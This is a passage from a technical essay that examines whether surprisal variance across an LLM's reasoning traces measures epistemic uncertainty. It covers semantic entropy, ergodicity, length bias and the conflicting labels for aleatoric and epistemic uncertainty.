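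Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including simple math word problems, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps, at least for answers about a sentence long. Both scores were entropies, so the comparison doesn't test surprisal variance.

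Semantic entropy still requires choosing how to group the texts. By the chain rule, dividing the groups more finely never lowers it, and it ranges from zero when all texts share one group to the full entropy of the texts when each has its own. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the underlying split in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. Their version holds for any concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy and variance, and for any conditioning variable.

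Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a bad grouping. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A person can spot this mistake by reading the groups, but there are no groups to read with an unobserved "latent cognitive state".

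### Semantic entropy since 2025

Researchers have since changed how they form the groups. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) convert each answer into a point in space and group nearby points, and their results are competitive with the original method's. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* describes a similar procedure in which an answer joins a group if its similarity to the group's first member exceeds a threshold. The definition of a group then depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

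Walha and colleagues use graded similarities instead of all-or-nothing groups, because "extremely high" is closer in meaning to "somewhat high" than to "moderate". In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as answers get longer. They attribute this to semantic entropy ignoring how similar answers are within and between groups.

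Another problem is that small samples make the usual estimates of semantic entropy too low, according to Liang and colleagues. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) offers a correction.

Long solutions are harder to group than short answers, because two of them may agree on some steps and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking each text into single claims and testing each claim with fresh questions. For reasoning, a common approach is to ignore the steps and group by answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) groups sampled solutions by their final answer, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups answers to multiple-choice questions by their letter. The resulting answer entropy is easy to compute and has a clear meaning, but it can't distinguish a sound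 derivation of 47 from a flawed one that reaches 47 by luck.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the discarded part, the entropy of wording given the meaning, also helps predict mistakes. On question-answering benchmarks, it correlated only weakly with correctness. That is a reason to doubt that H(Y|s), which is half of the formula for the between-path term, carries much information about errors. But they used models that are small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters), and the answers were short. They also compared different questions, whereas the between-path term depends on differences between paths for the same question.

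Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of five sampled answers that are all wrong in the same way, so their semantic entropy is zero. If each distinct answer counts as a path, the between-path term would also be zero, because there is only one path. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore also considers the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, which may be low even when all the samples agree.

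The hidden state may also help. When Liang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered trivia questions correctly, features based on meaning gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding features from the token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding the hidden state raised it to 0.908. The hidden state helped most with confident errors. Unlike semantic entropy, however, these classifiers must be trained on questions with known answers.

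## Text length and the variance along a single text

ODAR's score needs no definition of a path because it never sorts texts into paths. It uses the time variance of a single trace, which Ma and colleagues justify with their ergodicity hypothesis. This conflicts with epistemic dominance, because if a trace follows one path throughout, the variance along it contains no information about how far apart the paths are.

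### One long run and many runs

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. If we draw a coin before every toss and then put it back, any long run has about 50% heads. This process is ergodic because one long run has about the same share of heads as many runs taken together. If we instead draw one coin at the start of each run and toss it 1,000 times, many runs taken together still have about 50% heads, but each run has either about 900 heads or about 100.

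If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a toss across many runs is 0.25 under both procedures. Along a single run with one coin, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other 0.16 is the variance between the coins, whose means are 0.4 above and below 0.5.

The same happens if we replace the coin with a reasoning path and the toss with the surprisal of a token. Let μ_s be the mean surprisal per token on path s, and let σ² be the variance of token surprisal around that mean. In a long trace that stays on one path, the time variance approaches σ². If we pooled the tokens of many traces, their variance would be σ² + Var(μ_s). The time variance leaves out Var(μ_s), which makes up the between-path term when all traces have the same length.

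Var[L] and the time variance also differ in scale. For 1,000 independent tokens with a variance of 1 each, Var[L] is 1,000 and the time variance is 1. Multiplying the time variance by the number of tokens would make the two equal here, but not when tokens are correlated. If neighboring tokens have a correlation of 0.2 and more distant ones have none, Var[L] rises to about 1,400 while the time variance stays at about 1.

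Ma and colleagues leave formatting tokens out of the variance to satisfy "the stationarity requirement implied by ergodicity". A process is stationary if its statistics don't depend on the position in the run. But a stationary process need not be ergodic. The second procedure is stationary, because every toss has the same 50% chance of heads before we know which coin came out of the bag, but it isn't ergodic.

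### What is known about ergodic text

By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a unique mixture of ergodic ones. We can think of generating a run as picking a component at random and then following it forever. In the example above, the components are the two coins. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017) gives an example with infinitely many components, in which the coin's chance of heads is itself a random number between 0 and 1.

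Dębowski applies this to language by imagining a book picked at random from a library. Words like "bijection" will be frequent if the book is about mathematics, and words like "fossil" if it is about paleontology. Reading more of the same book doesn't bring these frequencies closer to the library's average. He states a theorem that a stationary process is non-ergodic exactly when its text has a random topic that persists. Here, a topic is a yes-or-no fact that varies from run to run and that a reader could infer, with a probability approaching 1, from longer and longer passages starting anywhere in the text.

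A reasoning path that lasts for a whole trace resembles such a topic. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns infinite stationary texts, and a trace is finite and usually begins and ends differently from its middle. Dębowski found that the number of distinct word-like strings in 35 plays by Shakespeare grows roughly as a power of the text's length, unlike in a random shuffle of the same characters. But he calls it a weak inductive inference to conclude from this that real language is strongly non-ergodic.

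Another result in the same paper is a bigger problem for ODAR. The frequencies in a single infinite run of a stationary process almost surely describe an ergodic process, even if the process that produced the run is not ergodic. So nobody can check the ergodicity hypothesis from one trace, however long. A handful of traces would allow a rough check. If each trace has 1,000 independent tokens and σ² = 1, the mean surprisals of different traces should have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A clearly larger spread would mean that something persists through each trace, though it could be a style as easily as a method.

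*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) treats a language model as a stationary source and uses the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. By this theorem, the average surprisal per token of an ergodic source converges to a single number that does not depend on the starting context. If the model were fully ergodic, all long texts would therefore have the same average and Var(μ_s) would be zero in the limit, which would remove the differences that make the between-path term large in long traces.

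*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the average surprisal of a long generated text is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text. The proof doesn't assume stationarity or ergodicity. It requires only an upper limit on token surprisal, which holds if, for example, no token that the sampler can pick has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

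The average entropy in this theorem is a random quantity that can differ from text to text. If the average entropy per token is 0.25 on one path and 0.35 on another, the average surprisal of a long trace will be near 0.25 on the first path and near 0.35 on the second. So the theorem allows large and lasting differences between paths, and it gives no reason to expect one trace to represent the others.

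The proof also helps explain where a large variance can come from. L is the sum of the entropies along the text plus the sum of the deviations, where a deviation is a token's surprisal minus the entropy at its position. Given the earlier text, each deviation averages zero, so deviations at different positions are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum grows at most in proportion to length. Any faster growth in Var[L] must involve differences between texts in total entropy.

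Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem by generating texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each token from the 100 most probable. In all the examples they plotted, the average surprisal stayed within two calculated standard deviations of the average entropy. Many of the very long texts were repetitive or ungrammatical, which doesn't matter for the theorem but makes them unrepresentative of coherent reasoning.

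### Ergodic in theory, but not at the length of a trace

Language models are ergodic in one sense. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat the contents of the window as the state of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. They prove that if the model keeps writing forever, the chain converges to the same long-run distribution whatever the prompt was.

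This doesn't help ODAR, because convergence may take far more tokens than any trace contains. For a window of K tokens, the distance from the long-run distribution after n tokens is at most (1 − 2ε) raised to the power ⌊n/K⌋ − 1, where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of whole windows written and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Until the text is two windows long, this bound is at least 1, which any distance satisfies. ODAR's answers have at most 1,024 tokens, a small fraction of one window. Once a chain has converged, its text also no longer depends on the prompt, so it is unrelated to the question.

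Low temperatures slow convergence further. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. Its chain converged after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but had not converged after a million steps at 0.2. These step counts don't apply to large models, but low temperatures probably slow convergence there too, and ODAR uses temperatures of 0.2 and 0.3.

For simpler models that look only at the last few tokens, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives two sufficient conditions for one run to be representative: every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. A trace that commits to an equation and never reconsiders it fails the first condition in practice. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that a model with a permanent end marker can't be ergodic either, because nothing else can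 follow the marker. We could avoid this technical problem by analyzing only the text before the marker, but a trace's commitment to one path is harder to set aside.

### How the two terms grow

Suppose every trace has T tokens and stays on one path. The surprisal of a trace on path s is then Tμ_s on average, so the between-path term is T²Var(μ_s). If the surprisals of different tokens are independent once the path is fixed, the within-path term is Tσ². Weak dependence, where correlations die out over a short distance, changes the constant but not the growth in proportion to T. The between-path share is

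T·Var(μ_s) / (σ² + T·Var(μ_s))

and it reaches 50% when T = σ²/Var(μ_s).

This generalizes the earlier example with two paths. The values below assume σ² = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for μ_s. Surprisal is now measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Tokens | Within-path term | Between-path term | Between-path share | Time variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
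| 100 | 100 | 25 | 20% | about 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 50% | about 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,621 | 72% | about 1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 83% | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 96% | about 1 |

Epistemic dominance fails for short answers and holds for long ones, even though the model's reasoning and the time variance are the same in every row.

The table also assumes that wording has no lasting effects. Suppose style varies within each path and shifts the mean surprisal of a whole trace, also with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 2,000 tokens, the within-path term becomes 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000, and the between-path share falls from 83% to 45%. The share never rises above 50%, however long the trace. So length favors the dominance of reasoning only to the extent that persistent differences come from the path rather than from style.

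### Traces that try several approaches

Inferring the variance along a single text from the variance across many texts would be more defensible if a single trace sampled many paths. Reasoning models often abandon one approach and start another in long traces. Suppose a model samples a new approach every m tokens, with the same probabilities each time. Over a long enough trace, the time variance then approaches σ² + Var(μ_s), as the pooled variance does.

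But switching between approaches also weakens their dominance. High and low means partly cancel within each trace, so the variance from the choice of approaches is Tm·Var(μ_s) instead of T²Var(μ_s). With the numbers above, a trace of 2,000 tokens that switches every 200 has a variance of 1,000 from its approaches and 2,000 from everything else. The approaches' share is 33%, compared with 83% for a trace that never switches, and it no longer grows with the length of the trace.

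Nor would the time variance be a usable measure of the difference. Switching raises it from 1 to 1.0025. Even for 2,000 independent, normally distributed values, the estimate of a variance of 1 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is more than ten times the change. (Token surprisals are much more skewed than a normal distribution, which makes the estimate noisier still.)

The score could still work for a different reason, because paths may differ in σ² as well as in μ_s. If the model predicts many tokens on a bad path with low confidence, those tokens could raise both the mean and the variance along the trace, so bad paths would have higher time variance. This explanation doesn't require ergodicity, but it concerns variance within paths, which ODAR's derivation attributes to wording.

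### Traces of different lengths

So far all traces had the same length, but real ones don't, and surprisal adds up over tokens. Let N be the length of a trace, and suppose that token surprisals are independent and have mean μ and variance σ² whatever the length. Grouping the traces by length and applying the law of total variance gives

Var[L] = E[N]σ² + μ²Var(N)

If mean surprisal is 0.3 nats per token and text length has a standard deviation of 500 tokens, the second term is 0.09 × 250,000 = 22,500. For an average length of 2,000 tokens and σ² = 1, the first term is 2,000. Differences in length therefore contribute more than twice the 10,000 that differences in mean surprisal contributed in the table.

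Suppose a model solves a problem by a short method with 1,500 tokens or by a long one with 2,500, equally often. Surprisal averages 450 nats for the short method and 750 for the long one, so each average is 150 nats from the overall mean. The between-path term is therefore 22,500, and its share of the variance is 92%. Both methods may be correct and give the same answer. If instead each method has a terse version with 1,500 tokens and a wordy one with 2,500, the same 22,500 falls within paths and the between-path share is zero.

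ODAR's token limits reduce this effect but don't remove it. With an average length of 600 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, length contributes 2,025 to the variance and the first term contributes 600, so length still accounts for 77% of the total.

Dividing each text's surprisal by its number of tokens would remove the effect in these examples, since every trace would average 0.3. ODAR's score similarly divides by the number of characters. But Ma and colleagues state epistemic dominance for the surprisal of the whole text, so an experiment could confirm their assumption just because some methods take longer to write out.

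### Length bias in uncertainty scores

In real models, mean surprisal per token varies with length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how several uncertainty scores change with output length. They sampled 2,000 items at random from each of several translation, summarization and school mathematics datasets, and fitted a straight line to each score against normalized length. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, total surprisal rose with length for both models they tested, while surprisal per token fell.

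They then subtracted the fitted trend from each score. For mathematics they also put back the part of the trend that reflects accuracy, because longer solutions were more often wrong. To compare the scores, they measured how much the average accuracy improves when one discards the most uncertain answers first. On this scale, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K were:

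| Score | Slope against length | Usefulness before correction | Usefulness after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 0.418 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Surprisal per token | −0.109 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.098 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Dividing by length therefore overcorrects, making long solutions look slightly more certain even though they are less accurate (the slope for accuracy was −0.277). Total surprisal already rises as accuracy falls, which is probably why the correction hardly improved it. For the other two scores, some of the gain may come from the correction's use of accuracy labels, which show that long solutions are more often wrong, rather than from removing a bias.

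Because the slope is negative, the formula for unequal lengths can also overstate the effect. If the short method averaged 0.32 nats per token and the long one 0.28, their total surprisals would be 480 and 700 nats. The between-path term would fall from 22,500 to 12,100, and its share of the variance from 92% to 86%.

The pattern is similar for short answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets with four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary than a mathematical solution does. Even so, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its total probability was −0.9, where −1 would mean that longer answers always had lower probability. When they divided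 by length, the correlation was weak and reversed, so longer answers looked somewhat more certain.

Both groups compared answers to different questions, whereas Var[L] measures variation among answers to the same question. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so part of the relationship could disappear when the question is held constant. Length would still add to total surprisal, which is a sum over tokens.

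Length can also make a poor uncertainty score look good. Santilli and colleagues judged correctness in several ways, including by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, a measure that favors short answers. With this measure, counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with established uncertainty methods at predicting mistakes. When another language model judged the answers, counting tokens came last. The second result is more credible, because the judge agreed with human raters on 450 answers almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

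Mathematical problems with a single numerical answer avoid this bias because a program can check the answer exactly. But accuracy on GSM8K falls with length, so a score that measured only length would have some success there. An experiment can show that surprisal variance detects doubtful reasoning only if the variance outperforms a token count.

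## Whether variation between reasoning paths is epistemic

Even if surprisal variance predicted mistakes better than a token count, it might not measure epistemic uncertainty. Ma and colleagues call the between-path term epistemic but do not say what knowledge or data would reduce it. The name comes from the older split in which s stands for a model's parameters.

### Splitting the variance over a model's weights

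The parameters of a neural network are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of a single best setting. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used such networks to predict a number y from an input x:

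y = f(x, z; W) + ε

Here W stands for the weights, ε is random noise, and z is a hidden random input that takes a new value for each prediction. Applying the law of total variance with W as the grouping variable gives

Var(y) = Var(E[y|W]) + E[Var(y|W)]

The epistemic part, Var(E[y|W]), shrinks as more data narrow the distribution over W. The aleatoric part comes from z and ε.

In a test problem that resembles a choice between two reasoning paths, Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 points for which y was 10 sin(x) half the time and 10 cos(x) the other half, plus noise with a variance of 1. At x = 0 the two branches have means of 0 and 10, so the variance between branches is 25 and the total is 26. If we treated each branch as a path, 96% of the variance would lie between paths and would be epistemic in ODAR's terminology. Depeweg and colleagues classify all of it as aleatoric, because even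 someone who knew the rule perfectly couldn't predict which branch the next point would come from. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose with x, as the training points became scarcer.

ODAR's path s is more like z than like W, because the model takes a new path for each text but uses the same weights for all of them.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model generated the data. They estimate it by randomly switching off parts of a network, which amounts to sampling its weights, and measuring how much the predictions change. If every sample has the same weights, the epistemic part of the variance is zero. They also argue that training on a large dataset removes most epistemic uncertainty, except for inputs unlike the training data.

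### Many texts from one set of weights

Sampling paths from one model therefore can't replace sampling weights. If we also had a distribution over weights, we could apply the law twice:

Var[L] = Var(E[L|W]) + E[Var(E[L|W,s]|W)] + E[Var(L|W,s)]

From left to right, the terms are the variance between weight settings, the variance between paths for the same weights, and the variance within a path. With fixed weights, the first term is zero and the other two are exactly ODAR's split. Both are aleatoric by the definition that Depeweg and colleagues use.

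Other work on Bayesian classifiers supports this. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, write that a single predicted distribution "cannot, by design, represent" epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to an agent with one such distribution. The value is zero because a single distribution can't express doubt about whether it is the right one, not because the agent knows everything.

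More knowledge can even raise the between-path term. Suppose a model can use only the short method from the earlier example, with an average surprisal of 450 nats, so its between-path term is zero. Further training adds an equally correct long method that averages 750 nats, and the model uses each method half the time. The between-path term rises to 22,500, but a measure of missing knowledge shouldn't rise because a model has learned a second correct method.

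### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the text

The main argument for calling this variation epistemic, as ODAR does, is that a math problem has one correct answer. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a solver who hesitates between 47 and 53 lacks knowledge, much like the person who doesn't know what "kichwa" means. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly calls a model's uncertainty about an example question entirely epistemic, because training on more data specific to that question could remove it.

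This is convincing for doubt about the answer, but that doubt is not the same as the between-path term. If paths are methods, the answer can be uncertain within a single path, and the between-path term can be large even when every path gives the same answer.

The opposing argument holds that the variation is aleatoric. It concerns a different unknown, which is the text the model will write next. Once the weights, question and temperature are fixed, studying the model further won't reveal which path the sampler will pick, just as studying a fair coin further won't predict the next toss.

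Even that depends on what we count as known. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, someone who knew the random number generator's seed could predict the whole text, provided their software rounded the same way on every run.

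A model could also settle the question about multiples by calculation, listing all of them with no new data and no change to its weights. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would never need to do this, because it knows every logical consequence of what it knows and would give 47 a probability of 1 from the start. The standard Bayesian framework therefore cannot represent doubt that calculation can remove. It seems reasonable to call such doubt epistemic, but then "epistemic" no longer means "reducible by more training data".

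Majority voting can also remove variation without removing ignorance. Suppose the correct answer is 47, and a model gives it in 70% of its runs and answers 53 in the rest. The majority answer among 101 runs will be 47 more than 99.99% of the time, so voting almost eliminates the variation. If the model instead answers 53 in 70% of its runs and 47 in the rest, voting reduces the variation just as much, but the majority answer is almost always wrong.

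If a model makes the same mistake in every run, there is no variation between its runs to remove, but comparing it with other models could expose the mistake. If three of four separately trained models always answer 47 and the fourth always answers 53, none of them varies across its own runs, but the variance between models is positive. If all four make the same mistake, the variance between models is also zero.

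### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A single language model may be able to represent epistemic uncertainty through in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some researchers think this works roughly like Bayesian inference, with the examples as data and the model's output distribution as an average over possible versions of the task. If so, some of the variation among texts from fixed weights would be epistemic in the older sense, because more examples would reduce it. This is probably the best theoretical case for ODAR's label.

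Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* that this requires exchangeability, meaning that the model's joint probability for a series of examples does not depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, the model then behaves as if a hidden parameter θ had generated the examples, which are independent once θ is known. Variation due to θ is epistemic, and the variation that remains when θ is known is aleatoric.

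Language models often violate exchangeability, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples and average the predictions. Because they can't observe θ, they add further inputs to the prompt, have the model generate the corresponding outputs, and measure how much uncertainty remains about the original question. The generated outputs give only partial information about θ, so the remaining uncertainty is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

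This supports ODAR only if a reasoning path resembles θ, which is a fact about the task, such as the rule that assigns labels to inputs, that more examples help to reveal. Two correct ways of counting multiples are not rival hypotheses about a fact, so no example could show that one is true and the other false. A path that takes a position on whether to subtract the overlap resembles θ more closely, because that question has a right answer. ODAR's formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of path.

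Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, start from the same Bayesian idea but choose the opposite labels. They gave Llama 2 models several sets of examples for tasks such as classifying the emotion in a sentence, and generated several outputs for each set. They call the average entropy for a single set epistemic, because they attribute it to the model and its settings. They call the extra entropy from changing the set aleatoric, because they regard the examples as data.

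### The same variation under different names

The labels conflict even among studies of mathematical reasoning. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) have several language models, called agents, debate a problem. They sample each agent's answers and split the entropy of the pooled answers into the average entropy within an agent, which they call aleatoric, and the disagreement between agents, which they call epistemic.

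Suppose two agents each answer 47 half the time and 53 the other half. Their pooled entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one agent always answers 47 and the other always answers 53, the pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. ODAR would label the first case epistemic, provided that 47 and 53 come from different reasoning paths.

Qiao and colleagues know that a mathematical answer is usually unique. They attribute the variation within an agent mainly to random generation, long prompts and poor use of the other agents' solutions, rather than to ambiguity in the problem. They call their reading of the two terms "operational" and don't claim that the aleatoric part is irreducible.

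Grünefeld and colleagues condition on the weights, as Depeweg and colleagues did. They estimate the epistemic part from how much a token's predicted probability changes when the weights change slightly, which requires only one trained model. They treat the entropy of the next-token distribution as aleatoric. So if a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens that lead to different methods, the split adds to its aleatoric uncertainty, even if one of the methods is wrong.

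*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* reverses ODAR's labels for a good reason. The question "What is the capital of South Africa?", for example, has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government. Variation between clarifications reflects ambiguity in the question, so the paper calls it aleatoric. Variation that remains after a clarification is supposed to reflect missing knowledge. The paper also uses the phrase "epistemic dominance", but to mean that variation within groups plays a large role.

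| Source | What defines a group | Average within groups | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depeweg and colleagues | Weights | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Weights | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Ma and colleagues | Reasoning path | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Qiao and colleagues | Agent | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Jayasekera and colleagues | Hidden task parameter | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
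| Ling and colleagues | Set of examples | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* | Clarification | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

Most of these schemes classify variation between groups as epistemic, but this doesn't support ODAR, because the groups differ from scheme to scheme. The rows for Ma and Qiao look the same, but the two papers give opposite labels to variation between a single agent's reasoning paths.

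Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose settling such conflicts by calling uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it. They criticize Hou and colleagues, whose clarification method the conformal-prediction paper adapts, for calling ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. Under their rule, ambiguity is epistemic for a system that can ask and effectively aleatoric for one that can't. The rule is clear, but it makes the label depend on the whole system, including its tools. Giving a model a calculator could change the same variation between paths from aleatoric to epistemic.

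### Criticism of the two labels

Some researchers doubt the usual split even when it conditions on weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) examines the entropy-based version. Consider a yes-or-no question, and let θ now be the probability of "yes". A learner who finds every θ from 0 to 1 equally plausible seems to know nothing, but the standard formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the learner rules out every value except 0 and 1, and finds those two equally plausible, the epistemic part rises to its maximum of 1 bit.

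Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula for the epistemic part, called mutual information, measures conflict between hypotheses and not ignorance. (Ling and colleagues cite this paper when they use mutual information as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is the reverse of the convention it describes.)

They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, this leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is random. In practice, estimated aleatoric uncertainty on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, also fell as the training set grew. It should have stayed the same, because the true value is a property of the task.

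Sale and colleagues replace entropy with variance, an approach that *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) had also derived from the law of total variance. For a yes-or-no question, the split is

θ̄(1 − θ̄) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

where θ̄ is the mean of θ and Var(θ) is the epistemic part. This corrects one fault. When the range of plausible values moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, the epistemic part based on entropy doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, although the learner's knowledge is no less precise. Var(θ) stays the same.

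However, it doesn't change the conclusion about the two extreme values. Var(θ) is 1/12 if every θ is equally plausible and 1/4 if only 0 and 1 remain. Sale and colleagues reply that it is controversial to require the uniform belief to have the highest epistemic uncertainty. Their reply is reasonable, because Wimmer and colleagues also require that epistemic uncertainty never falls when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Moving all the probability from the uniform belief to the two extremes spreads it in this way, so the two requirements are compatible only if both beliefs have the same, maximal epistemic uncertainty.

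This variance-based work does not support ODAR, although both use the same law. Sale and colleagues split the variance of outcomes and assume that a distribution over θ is already available, whereas ODAR splits the variance of surprisal and has no such distribution.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use an example in which only two models remain plausible to show how much definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. The uncertainty is maximal if it means disagreement between plausible models, but almost minimal if it means the number of models that remain plausible. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't contain enough information to tell how high it is.

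They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Those experiments tested methods such as ensembles of image classifiers, not paths from one language model, so the correlations may not hold for ODAR's within-path and between-path terms. If they did, that might help ODAR, because the total variance would rank questions in nearly the same order as the between-path term, even without epistemic dominance.

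In a conversation, a chatbot's uncertainty about what the user means is epistemic (reducible) while it can ask for clarification, aleatoric (irreducible) once it stops asking, and epistemic again if it thinks of another question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an argument from engineering that modelers use the two terms only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. They still accept that the terms are useful, for example when choosing new training data, but ask researchers to define them and to say what each estimate is for.

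Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, which includes a prediction's uncertainty, how reducible that uncertainty is, the prediction's accuracy and the spread of the data. They start from a decision and a loss, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action given current beliefs. The reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall after new data.

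Suppose a solver believes that the answer is 47 with probability 0.7 and 53 with probability 0.3, and loses 1 point for a wrong answer. The best action is to answer 47, which has an expected loss of 0.3, so the uncertainty is 0.3. A reliable check, if we treat its result as new data, would reduce the uncertainty to zero, so all of it is reducible. Finding out whether the solution will contain "hence" or "thus" would normally not reduce it. This captures the difference between reasoning and wording that ODAR is meant to capture, without using surprisal. The uncertainty still depends on the solver's own beliefs, so a solver who is certain of 53 has an uncertainty of zero even if 53 is wrong.

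Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, instead classify uncertainty by its origin. They call the usual two categories too crude and propose four sources: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding process that turns these probabilities into text. Some of the uncertainty in the token probabilities and the decoding process comes from the input and the weights.

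Reasoning is not one of the four sources, so on this account variation between reasoning paths comes from something else. When the question and the weights are fixed, variation in reasoning and variation in wording both come from decoding. Classifying variation by origin therefore can't replace ODAR's distinction between them.

### What a defensible label would need

Anyone who calls the between-path term epistemic should say what is unknown and what would make it known. For a mathematical problem, the obvious unknown is the correct answer, and more training, a longer calculation or a hint could help the model find it. If that is the unknown, paths should be grouped by answer rather than by method.

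The label would then be testable, because it would imply that the remedy should shrink the between-path term and leave most of the within-path term in place. In the problem about multiples, a researcher could tell the model that 6 numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5, and check whether the answer 53 disappears and the between-path term falls. A useful comparison would be a prompt of similar length that gives no help with the overlap, because any change to the prompt could make the texts more uniform. Until someone has shown such an effect, "between-path variance" is a safer name than "epistemic uncertainty".

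## Resampling experiments that hold part of the reasoning fixed

The most direct way to measure the between-path term, whatever we call it, is nested sampling, which means sampling several paths and then several texts for each path. No published paper seems to report both variance terms for surprisal on reasoning tasks, but several groups have held part of a trace fixed, resampled the rest, and checked how much the final answer still changes.

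### Nested sampling and its estimator

The simplest version uses a prefix, meaning the first part of a trace, as the path:

1. Generate m traces for one question.
2. Cut each trace after its first k tokens.
3. Generate n continuations from each prefix, with the same settings.
4. Add up the surprisal of every resulting text.

Let W be the variance of surprisal among texts with the same prefix, averaged over the m prefixes. Let B be the variance of the m path means. The estimates are then

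within-path term = W

between-path term = B − W/n

The subtraction is necessary because each path mean comes from only n texts. Its random error has a variance of about W/n, which inflates the spread of the path means. Suppose n = 10, B = 5 and W = 30. The error accounts for 30/10 = 3 of the 5, so the between-path term is 2 and its share of the variance is 2/32, or 6%. Without the correction, the share would be 5/35, or 14%.

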